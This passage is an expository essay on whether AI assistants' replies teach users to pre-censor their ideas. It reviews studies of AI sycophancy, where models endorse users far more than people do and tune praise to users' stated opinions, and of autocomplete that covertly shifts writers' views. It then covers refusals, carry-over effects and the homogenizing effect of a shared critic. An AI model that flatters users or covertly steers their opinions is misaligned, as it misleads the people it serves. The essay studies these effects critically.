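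## How an assistant's replies teach users what it approves

A user who has never argued about libraries with an assistant can still judge it by hundreds of its replies on other subjects. In those replies, the assistant has praised her work, corrected it, added a caution, declined a request or returned her paragraph with a sentence missing. Each kind of reply gives her a different reason, sometimes a poor one, to think the assistant likes or dislikes something.

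### Praise

AI assistants tend to approve of what people tell them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

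Users learn little from an assistant's praise if it praises almost everything. Suppose an assistant praises 95% of sound paragraphs and 85% of weak ones, and a student thinks hers is equally likely to be either. Praise should raise her estimate that it is sound only from 50% to 53%. If the assistant doesn't praise it, her estimate should fall to 25%. A flattering assistant could therefore make a lukewarm reply feel like a reprimand. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so perhaps users notice disapproval only when the assistant openly objects.

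Praise also depends on what users say about their own work. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive with the remark in 94.7% of comparisons when the user claimed to really like the piece, but in only 2.2% when the user claimed to really dislike it. A student who is proud of her case for closing the library would learn that the assistant approves of it, but she might learn the opposite if she apologized for it.

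### Corrections

Naveed and Fain also tested how people react to an assistant that disagrees with them. They used instructions to create four versions of the same model. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the last had no special instructions. In the first experiment, 200 people each talked to one version about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

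Although the accuracy-first version was instructed to be respectful, people rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They were also less satisfied with it. Their confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the version without special instructions, but the overall difference between the four versions was not quite significant after a correction for multiple tests. Disagreement was unpleasant and may have made some people less sure of their opinions, but it didn't make them noticeably more likely to change them. People changed their opinion ratings in 36 to 39% of discussions with each version.

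In the second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and another to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback. People using the accuracy-first assistant lengthened their emails by an average of about 15 words, compared with 7 for people using the mildly sycophantic one, and the final quality was about the same. So the more critical assistant did not make people write less. However, the net word count doesn't show how much people deleted, and a complaint about headphones contains few ideas that anyone would suppress.

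A user who is corrected may learn that her claim was false, and will then probably check similar claims in future, as she should. Or she may learn that the assistant objects to that kind of claim, and start avoiding it even when she has good evidence. Only the second lesson would lead to pre-censoring, and Naveed and Fain's experiments don't distinguish between the two.

### Caveats and moral comments

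In Naveed and Fain's tests on personal dilemmas and debatable statements, the model without special instructions avoided direct disagreement in 81% of its replies. A caveat may be the clearest objection a user of such a model ever sees, and someone who uses it every day might come to read "others may see this differently" as polite disagreement. That reading could easily be wrong, because the same sentence might reflect the developer's general caution or a real gap in the evidence.

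Moral comments are less ambiguous, and there is evidence that they affect what people write. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. For half of them the AI approved of what they had done, and for the others it disapproved. The disapproving AI was instructed to remain polite but treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Afterwards, people who had talked to the approving AI rated themselves as more in the right than the others did, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends.

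In two related experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a quarrel, read a single AI reply and, a few minutes later, wrote a message to the other person involved. Among those who read a reply disapproving of their behaviour, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one.

This is one of the more relevant results for the conjecture, but it has limits. The participants had just read the verdict, whereas the student had to imagine hers. There was no neutral group, so the difference could have arisen because disapproval made people contrite or because approval made them stubborn. The verdict may also have persuaded people without their caring whether the AI thought well of them. One of the two experiments supports this reading. It attributed identical replies to either an AI or a human, and although participants trusted the supposed human more, the verdict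 influenced their judgments about equally in both cases. If a wish for approval had caused the effect, the more trusted source should probably have had more influence.

### Refusals

When an assistant declines a request, the user learns that something about it was unacceptable, though not always what. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge refusals. They gave 480 Americans prewritten questions to ask a chatbot, each with a motive to act out. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find material that could offend certain groups. The chatbot gave a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal, and the participant rated the reply. Each person did this eight times.

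One question asked how ethically appropriate the reply was. To see what influenced the answers, the researchers calculated *eta squared* (η²), the share of all the variation in ratings that is associated with one factor:

η² = variation associated with the factor ÷ total variation

In the experiment, the kind of reply the chatbot gave, such as a full answer or a refusal, accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.219). Whether the user meant harm accounted for almost none (η² = 0.0004).

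| Reply, compared with a full answer | Ethically appropriate | Frustrated | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −2.36 | +2.85 | +1.58 |
| Refusal with a reason | −1.45 | +2.31 | +1.20 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −1.71 | +2.27 | +1.10 |
| Vague, partial answer | −0.62 | +1.11 | +0.26 |

The numbers are points on seven-point scales. "Disturbed" means that the person felt bothered, hurt or distressed by how the chatbot handled the request.

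Zheng and colleagues conclude that what models do strongly shapes what people believe models should do. That goes somewhat beyond what they measured, because the question was about the reply people had just seen and told them to consider how helpful it was. A separate question asked whether the chatbot should have complied. The motive also mattered more than its tiny η² suggests. People acting out a harmless motive rated a vague answer about as appropriate as a full one, while people acting out a harmful motive rated it about 1.2 points lower.

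These ratings are opinions about how chatbots should behave, and they don't show that refusals change what people think of their own ideas. They are slight evidence against that effect, because people who had learned from a refusal that their request was improper should have found the refusal appropriate, but participants found it less appropriate than an answer. Someone who asks for jokes and gets a refusal may decide that the chatbot is prudish. The participants also hadn't thought of the questions themselves, so they had little reason to take a refusal personally.

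The vague answers had a different effect because they gave no sign that anything had been left out. A user who doesn't notice a refusal can't learn a rule from it. She may instead conclude that there is little to say about the subject and drop the idea, without expecting anyone to disapprove of it.

### Rewrites that leave something out

Users can compare a rewrite with the original to see which words the assistant removed, but the assistant usually doesn't explain why. Suppose the student had typed her paragraph and asked for a tighter version, and the assistant had cut the sentence about how few residents borrow books. It might have done so for length or because the sentence repeated an earlier point. If she took the cut as disapproval, she might leave out such sentences next time. If she didn't compare the two versions, she would lose the sentence without learning anything about the assistant's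 preferences.

Repeated cuts could teach a writer more. If an assistant removes her jokes from every rewrite, she may stop making them, whether or not she imagines a reader who dislikes jokes. The experiments on feedback don't test any of this, and Naveed and Fain prohibited their assistants from rewriting the emails.

### Why easy approval might still matter

If an assistant praises every idea, users who come to expect this have no reason to soften theirs. Because sycophancy is so common, this may be the simplest argument against the conjecture that anticipating an assistant's approval leads people to censor themselves.

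People can still come to want praise that is given easily. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to the approving AI trusted it more, rated its replies more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again than people who had talked to the disapproving one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

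The same researchers studied 1,364 people, who either used no AI or talked to one of these AIs about personal matters every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family.

Wanting approval makes people cautious only if they think they could lose it. A sycophantic assistant gives people a reason to value its approval but also makes that approval seem secure. Users might still think they could lose it if they believed they had earned it. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A user who thinks the assistant is impartial and has praised her for being reasonable may expect it to object when she isn't.

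Occasional criticism could have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated AI replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell when replies became sycophantic. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results, but that study compared approval only with disapproval, with no moderate version. If both findings are right, people would value approval most from an assistant that usually agrees but sometimes doesn't, and they would also risk losing that approval.

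None of these experiments measured whether people held back ideas to keep an AI's approval. The three-week study found no difference in intellectual humility between users of the sycophantic AI and users of the neutral one, and no reliable difference in how certain they felt. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and their colleagues, people who had discussed a problem with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (*d* = 0.26). Feeling finished with the subject might lead them to say less about it to their friends, but that would differ from holding back for fear of someone's reaction.

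### Users who see through the flattery

Some users decide that an assistant's praise is worthless. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes Reddit users who tested ChatGPT by proposing business plans they knew were bad, or by posing as someone else. Others compared its answers with those of rival assistants. One had learned to skip past the compliments to the content. Another gave up on a project after deciding that ChatGPT's encouragement had been flattery. A third switched to Grok because it had called an offensive joke rude, and the user preferred that honesty.

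Some of these users hid their opinions from ChatGPT by wording their questions neutrally. This looks like pre-censoring, but they did it to stop ChatGPT from agreeing with them. Others welcomed the validation, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation.

People who think an assistant's praise is meaningless have less reason to seek it, so they should be less likely to internalize the assistant as an audience. But recognizing flattery may not be enough to resist it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic AI. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the AI slightly less and see it as slightly less objective (*d* of 0.11 to 0.18), but they felt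 just as understood as people who saw no warning. It also didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, though the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Users can apparently enjoy praise even when they distrust it. But the influence that persisted after the warning in this experiment was the kind that makes people more confident. The experiment doesn't show that an assistant's imagined disapproval would still affect people after a warning.

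### What models favour in creative work

People can infer some of an assistant's preferences from its replies. Researchers can also measure them by having models judge many pieces of work. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models how important 26 standards that people use to judge creativity were. All six ranked standards related to novelty near the top and gave little weight to whether an idea was fashionable or came from a famous brand.

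The models then rated 1,103 ideas that people had produced, such as ways to save water. Their average ratings correlated moderately (0.50) with those of trained human judges. In another experiment, people and models rated the creativity of 15 products. Adding a sentence about, for example, a product's prestigious brand raised people's ratings by 0.18 points and the models' by a negligible 0.01.

People who believe that AI favors analysis could therefore be badly wrong about how it judges creative work. Applicants who expected an AI judge described themselves as less creative, while these models put novelty first. The two findings aren't strictly comparable, because Lyu and colleagues told the models to judge creativity, and a model that screens job applicants may put other qualities first. The six models also differed. Two treated 20 of the 26 standards as important and another only 11, so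 an accurate guess about one assistant might be wrong about another.

Models can also have preferences that nobody would guess from their replies. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by AI models, then had people and an AI judge rate them on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them. The AI judge rated the AI-written stories higher on all 11. The human judges rated them reliably higher on only two, authenticity and elaboration.

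| Average rating out of 5 | Human judges: human stories | Human judges: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The size of the bias varies. For creativity, the AI judge's preference was no larger than the human judges', and it counts as reliable only because the AI gave nearly every story full marks. The gap in novelty is more striking. For the human-written stories, the AI's ratings for surprise barely correlated with people's (0.01), and its ratings for creativity depended most on how elaborate a story was. However, Tutone and colleagues tested only one AI judge, and other models may be less biased.

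A writer who showed this judge her story would probably have received close to 5 out of 5 for creativity. She would have correctly concluded that it approved of her work, but she couldn't have discovered that it rated machine-written stories higher. Researchers found this preference only by comparing the scores of 200 stories.

### Why a wrong guess can last

Pre-censoring depends on what the user thinks the assistant would say. If the student believes it would call her paragraph one-sided, she has the same reason to cross it out whether or not she is right. She may well be wrong. On three sets of questions about philosophy, language research and politics, Naveed and Fain's model without special instructions matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time. The assistant's real preferences could still matter, because they influence the replies from which she forms her guess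 and would affect her grade if an AI marked the paper.

Using an assistant more often should make people better at guessing what it will approve of, mainly by correcting their overconfident guesses. A user who wrongly expects approval learns of her mistake when she shares her idea, but one who wrongly expects disapproval keeps the idea to herself and doesn't find out. Even after months of use, some users could therefore still think a very agreeable assistant is strict. They could check by typing in the ideas they had dropped, much as the sceptics on Reddit test assistants with bad business plans.

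## What remains when the assistant is gone

If months with an assistant had taught the student to expect a reprimand, the effect should also appear in work she does without it. Few experiments have looked for this, because most studies of AI and writing end while participants still have the assistant. Two of the most striking results on AI and opinion come from studies that ended this way.

### Opinions that shift during co-writing

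In experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays on debatable questions. Some wrote alone. Others used an editor that suggested continuations of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The researchers had instructed the AI to take one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a writer typed "In my view," and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

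In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing, and the AI's suggestions favoured it. On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. About 30% of those who saw suggestions accepted none, but their opinions were also closer to the AI's. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect.

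People decided for themselves whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group to begin with. The second experiment has a better baseline because it recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Unlike people who wrote alone, those who wrote with the AI moved from their earlier opinions towards the position its suggestions supported. Warning those using the AI about its bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference.

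The people who ignored the suggestions had just read the AI's arguments, which could have influenced them even if they never imagined an audience or guessed what it liked. So although something other than copying moved them, this doesn't clearly support the conjecture. About three-quarters of those who wrote with the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. They seem unlikely to have been seeking the approval of an assistant that, as far as they could tell, had no side.

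Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found the AI's arguments easier to recall. None of these involves wanting approval. The third best fits the people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions, but the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between the explanations. They also measured only short-term effects, so they can't show whether anyone's opinion was still different a month later.

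For *Reactive Writers*, researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated AI, replaying each session so they could explain what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, when a writer is often working out what to say next. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one participant, who began typing faster to keep the suggestions away.

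The study also analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about four times as high if the AI had suggested it at least once. In the words that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Part of this link may exist because the AI based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so someone who had started on addiction would probably have seen more suggestions about it. But people with a critical assistant also wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, which is harder to explain this way.

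Writers did lose ideas. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Like the student's essay, this one left out some of the writer's own points, but the writer hadn't dropped them to avoid disapproval. Other participants argued against a suggestion they disliked, which people seeking the AI's approval would be unlikely to do, though the topic they were writing about still came from the AI.

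A third study is closer to the example of the student's milder paragraph. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they liked. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to take a neutral position. However, only 27 people relied on it that heavily, and they had chosen to do so. The chatbot had also generated much of their text, so the neutrality may have come from the chatbot. The researchers didn't ask anyone to write a second essay without it.

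### Taking the assistant away

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 university students two creative tasks a day for a week. In one, the students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a pen or a brick. In the other, they proposed new features for a product. Everyone worked alone on the first day. From day 2 to day 6, 31 of the students used ChatGPT and the other 30 continued alone. On day 7, the researchers removed ChatGPT and everyone worked alone again. A month later, everyone listed uses for a sponge without help.

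To measure how alike the answers were, the researchers used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, or vector. For two answers with vectors *A* and *B*, the similarity is

cos(θ) = (*A* · *B*) / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖)

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, which means the software treats the answers as equivalent. The score falls as the answers' meanings diverge.

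| Average similarity, uses for an object | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone alone | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Day 6, last day with ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Day 7, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the difference disappeared as soon as the students lost access to ChatGPT. A small difference remained, and on day 30 it was larger than chance would readily produce. The former ChatGPT users' answers also shared more identical strings of characters on both later occasions. A third measure, the spread of the answers, was less consistent. The spread was no narrower on day 7 in the task about objects, but it was narrower on day 30.

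This is some evidence of carry-over, but it comes from 61 students, and the last measurement used a single object. Because similarity is measured in pairs and each student's answers count in many of them, a few students who happened to think alike could raise the average for a group of 31.

The results also show little sign that anyone held ideas back. On day 7, the former ChatGPT users' answers covered an average of 5.71 categories of use, compared with 5.80 for the others. On day 30, they covered 5.39, compared with 4.27. The former users had spent five days reading ChatGPT's suggestions and may have learned to think of the same kinds of use. It also seems unlikely that students would worry about what a chatbot thought of their ideas for using a sponge.

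Liu and colleagues warn that relying on ChatGPT could erode people's creative skills, but their data don't show this. Students who used ChatGPT did much better while they had it, then fell back to roughly the level of those who never had it. In one table, the ChatGPT users scored reliably higher for novelty on day 30, although the text reports no difference. Five days may be too short for a skill to fade, and a study this small could miss a moderate decline.

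People can also keep repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In the second experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 199 people did a classification task, about half of them with help from a biased AI. Those who had used the AI continued to make the kind of error it had recommended after they no longer had its help. They seem to have learned a wrong rule from a source they took to be competent, which is closer to informational conformity than to seeking approval.

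An assistant's lasting effect on people may depend on how it worked with them. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who developed product ideas with an assistant that asked them questions ended up with more varied ideas than they started with. If they kept asking themselves such questions later, as Vygotsky's account would predict, the habit would make their ideas less alike. The experiment didn't test what they did without the assistant.

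### Playing fair after the AI has stopped learning

Treiman and colleagues found clearer evidence that behaviour can outlast the reason for it. Their participants rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game while training an AI, and they continued to do so in the second round, when no AI was learning from them.

Treiman and colleagues call the lasting change a habit. Psychologists often test for habits by changing an outcome's value and seeing whether people keep responding as before. The second round resembles such a test, because the behaviour continued after the training had lost its purpose. But habits usually need repetition, and one round of bargaining provides very little. In one experiment in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, by comparison, people practised at home for six days and saw some of the cues 518 times.

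Kool's other explanation, that people naturally tend to reject unfair offers, would also account for both rounds. In three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants could have earned more, both immediately and later, by deliberately teaching an AI to accept unfair offers, but they mostly rejected such offers. If rejecting them felt right, the thought of training an AI may only have prompted participants to start, and they had no reason to change their behavior afterwards.

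The persistence in the ultimatum game contrasts with the AI assessment effect, where people who had described themselves as analytical to an AI did so less when a human took over. They had someone new to impress. In the second round of the ultimatum game, the AI had stopped learning, but no new audience had replaced it. A private draft is more like the game. If the comparison holds, habits from writing to an AI might persist in private writing until the writer starts thinking about another reader, but no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

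### The assistant's words in ordinary speech

Unscripted speech is a good place to look for carry-over, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched 824,634 podcast episodes, screened to exclude scripted speech, for words that ChatGPT used unusually often. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they used a combination of other words whose popularity had followed the same course before its release.

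In podcasts about science and technology, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though less certain in education, and sports podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly found that words typical of AI, such as "significant", became more common in talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers may have written those talks in advance, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

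Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether a conversation with a chatbot could cause such a change. In it, 496 people played 12 rounds of a game in which they identified pictures from a chatbot's descriptions. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present, for a hypothetical human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

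This is direct evidence of carry-over, though only over a few minutes, because the chatbot had gone and the next listener was supposed to be human. Part of the effect may be a sensible guess that another player of the same game would expect the same terms. When participants simply chose which word they preferred, 63% of their choices matched the chatbot's, compared with 50% by chance. They were unlikely to be seeking approval in either case, because hardly any of them knew that the chatbot had a preferred word, and people adopt each other's words to a similar extent in human conversation.

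Saying "mug" also didn't require anyone to give up an opinion. These results support the first half of what the teacher in Wan and Hwang's interviews described, which was keeping an assistant's manner. They don't show whether people also keep its supposed opinions.

### Avoiding words that sound like AI

The rise of "delve" in podcasts reversed after mid-2024, and by early 2026 its use was about 35% below the estimate in a sample covering all subjects. OpenAI's newer models also used the word less, so people were presumably hearing it less often. That could explain a return to the old level, but not a fall below it. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began avoiding the word once the public associated it with AI.

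*Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a University of Amsterdam master's thesis (Mezeklieva, 2026), cites people on social media who said they had given up "delve" or the em dash because readers took them as signs of AI. Meanwhile "significant", which is also common in chatbot text but attracted less discussion, continued to spread. This is roughly what we would expect if writers were responding to the words' reputation, since they can only avoid words they know other people suspect.

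Doshi and Li, in *Writing in Symbiosis*, found a similar reversal in computer science papers and in messages on Discord, a chat platform. They counted a text as more AI-like if a recent language model could predict it more easily than a model trained only on writing from before ChatGPT. This measure rose in early 2023, by 23% on Discord and 15% in the papers. By 2024 it had fallen from its peak by 18% on Discord and 12% in the papers. Doshi and Li attribute the fall to writers avoiding a stigmatized style. But the measure cannot show motives, and it could also have fallen because fewer people pasted in raw chatbot text or because chatbots' own style changed.

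Mezeklieva tested whether people could keep up this kind of avoidance in an online experiment. Each participant edited a news article to make it read as more human than a simulated AI's work, then passed it to the next person. The AI had supposedly absorbed all the earlier edits, so old tricks would no longer work. Participants judged that they kept finding new ways to sound human. But the articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied as they passed from person to person, while sentence complexity showed no comparable trend. The participants were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how many people edit this way by choice. It does suggest that trying not to sound like a machine can make writing plainer without making it more distinctive.

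Students have a particular reason to worry, because teachers may run their work through software that estimates whether AI wrote it. Mezeklieva argues that such software and human readers are both unreliable, and that the social consequences of suspicion give writers a reason to make their prose unlike AI's. A student might therefore choose simpler words than she would like, which could make the software more likely to flag her work. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays by people writing English as a foreign language. When they simplified the vocabulary of essays by American schoolchildren, the detectors wrongly flagged more of them.

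A writer who deletes "meticulous" for this reason is guessing what an imagined reader will object to and changing her text before anyone has seen it. This is pre-censoring, at least of a word, so people evidently can do what the conjecture describes. But she is imagining a suspicious teacher, an editor or a detector, and she fears the verdict that a machine wrote her work. Because an accusation of cheating can have serious consequences, Schauer's account of deterrence fits her case better than a wish to please an assistant does.

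The two fears can also lead to opposite choices. Someone who wants an assistant's approval would replace a one-sided argument with a balanced one, but someone who wants to prove she is human might keep the one-sided argument, because people expect a chatbot to set out several sides of a question. If the student had been more afraid of her teacher's software than of being called one-sided, she might have kept her paragraph about the library.

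### Telling approval apart from habit, copying and lost practice

Researchers could give some people an assistant for several months, give others none, and then have everyone write alone. Any difference between the groups might come from internalized approval, but it might also have one of three simpler causes.

| Possible cause | What would change in unassisted writing | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
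| Internalized approval | Ideas the writer expects the assistant to dislike go missing, and other ideas remain | None of these experiments |
| Habit | A response continues after it has lost its purpose | Treiman and colleagues: people still rejected more unfair offers |
| Copied style | The assistant's words, structure or typical examples appear, whatever the writer thinks it approves | Yakura and colleagues: people kept a chatbot's words for several minutes |
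| Lost practice | Ideas of every kind become fewer or weaker than those of people who had no assistant | Liu and colleagues: no decline below the other group after five days of use |

People who misjudge their assistant would be especially informative. Suppose an assistant has praised every blunt argument a user has shown it, but she still expects it to disapprove of them because of its reputation. If she drops blunt arguments when she works without it, but keeps equally difficult ones she thinks it would approve of, she can't have learned her caution from its replies. Lost practice wouldn't explain the difference either, because it should weaken both kinds of argument.

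Habit is harder to rule out, since someone who began holding back for approval might continue without thinking about the assistant. Researchers could try to change what people believe the assistant likes. Goergen and colleagues did this with a few minutes of writing, but regular users might need a few weeks with a version that openly welcomes blunt arguments. If people then included the missing ideas in their private drafts, they had probably been leaving them out because of the reaction they expected. If they believed the assistant would welcome such ideas but still left them out, habit would be the better explanation. People who had only lost practice should improve by writing without the assistant, whatever they believed it liked.

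## What is lost when many people imagine the same reader

If the student drops her argument for closing the library, someone else in her seminar may still raise it. That becomes less likely if everyone else who thought of it imagines the same assistant disapproving. A habit that does little harm to each writer could therefore do considerable harm to the group.

Suppose ten people have the same unusual idea. Each of them has an inner critic, and each critic rejects the idea with probability one half. If the critics are separate, say one person's strict aunt and another's former teacher, and their verdicts are independent, the chance that all ten people drop the idea is

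(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

If all ten people imagine the same assistant and expect the same verdict from it, they either all drop the idea or all keep it, so the chance that the idea is lost is one half.

In both cases, five people speak up on average, so a survey of how often people keep such ideas to themselves would show 50% either way. The loss appears only if someone tracks particular ideas. Out of 1,000 such ideas, the group with separate critics would hear roughly 999, and the group with the shared critic roughly 500. The second group would hear each of its 500 from all ten people, but the ninth and tenth add little.

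A shared critic can make it more likely that nobody voices a good idea, even if it has better judgment than the critics it replaces. Suppose ten people have the same good idea, and each consults a separate critic that independently rejects good ideas half the time. On average five people speak up, and the chance that nobody does is about 0.1%. If they all consult the same critic, and it rejects good ideas only 10% of the time, nine speak up on average, but the chance that nobody does rises to 10%, because everyone gets the same verdict. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a related result about hiring. When employers all adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the one each would have used alone.

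Researchers have argued about shared judges most in the context of hiring. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) warned that if decision-makers share the same systems, the same people may be rejected everywhere, although their own tests had mixed results. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one either way. This is much like the five speakers in the example. However, rejecting an applicant leaves the job open for someone else, whereas dropping an idea doesn't make anyone think of another. When the student dropped her idea, she replaced it with a paragraph that many of her classmates could have written.

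Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single judge loses the information many judges would bring and tends to favour familiar candidates over unfamiliar ones. An unusual idea is in the same position. But they also point out that different people make the same mistakes, such as overrating attractive applicants. Ten students from a town that loves its library may all imagine a reader who would object to closing it, even if none of them has used a chatbot.

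### When people share a critic only partly

Most groups would fall somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose each of the ten people consults the shared critic with probability *s* and a critic of their own the rest of the time. Each critic still rejects the idea half the time. The chance that all ten drop it is

½ × [((1 + *s*)/2)¹⁰ + ((1 − *s*)/2)¹⁰]

The first term covers the cases in which the shared critic rejects the idea, and the second the cases in which it approves.

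| Chance that each person consults the shared critic | Chance that all ten drop the idea |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20% | 1 in 325 |
| 50% | 1 in 36 |
| 80% | 1 in 6 |
| 100% | 1 in 2 |

The average number of speakers is five in every row. Consulting the shared critic occasionally does little damage, but the risk rises steeply once people consult it about half the time.

Using different assistants would help only if the assistants judged differently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once. Kohli converts such overlap into a number of effective votes:

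effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

*k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. If ten people's inner critics were this correlated, the model behind the table gives a chance of about 1 in 16 that all ten would drop the idea. The comparable figures for human judges were between four and six independent votes, so people's judgments also overlap, but less.

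The overlap may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Models also tend to produce similar ideas. In a study by Wenger and Kenett, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, 22 chatbots' answers to creativity tests were more alike than those of 102 people. Some claims overstate the similarity. An earlier paper reported that when many models wrote a metaphor about time, their answers formed just two main clusters, one about a river and the other about a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* About 80% of the answers mentioned a river, but the rest were spread over many other comparisons, such as a pickpocket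 or a glacier. They also argue that answers to the same prompt always look somewhat alike, so researchers need to compare them with human answers before they can say how uniform the models are.

The conjecture concerns an imagined critic, so none of this settles how similar that critic would be from one person to the next. Two people who use the same sycophantic assistant may expect opposite verdicts from it because it has agreed with both of them. People who use different assistants, or none, may still share the belief that AI favours analysis over intuition, as Goergen and colleagues' applicants did. A common stereotype like this could lead people to imagine the same critic, even if it doesn't match any actual assistant.

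### Whether ideas have become less varied

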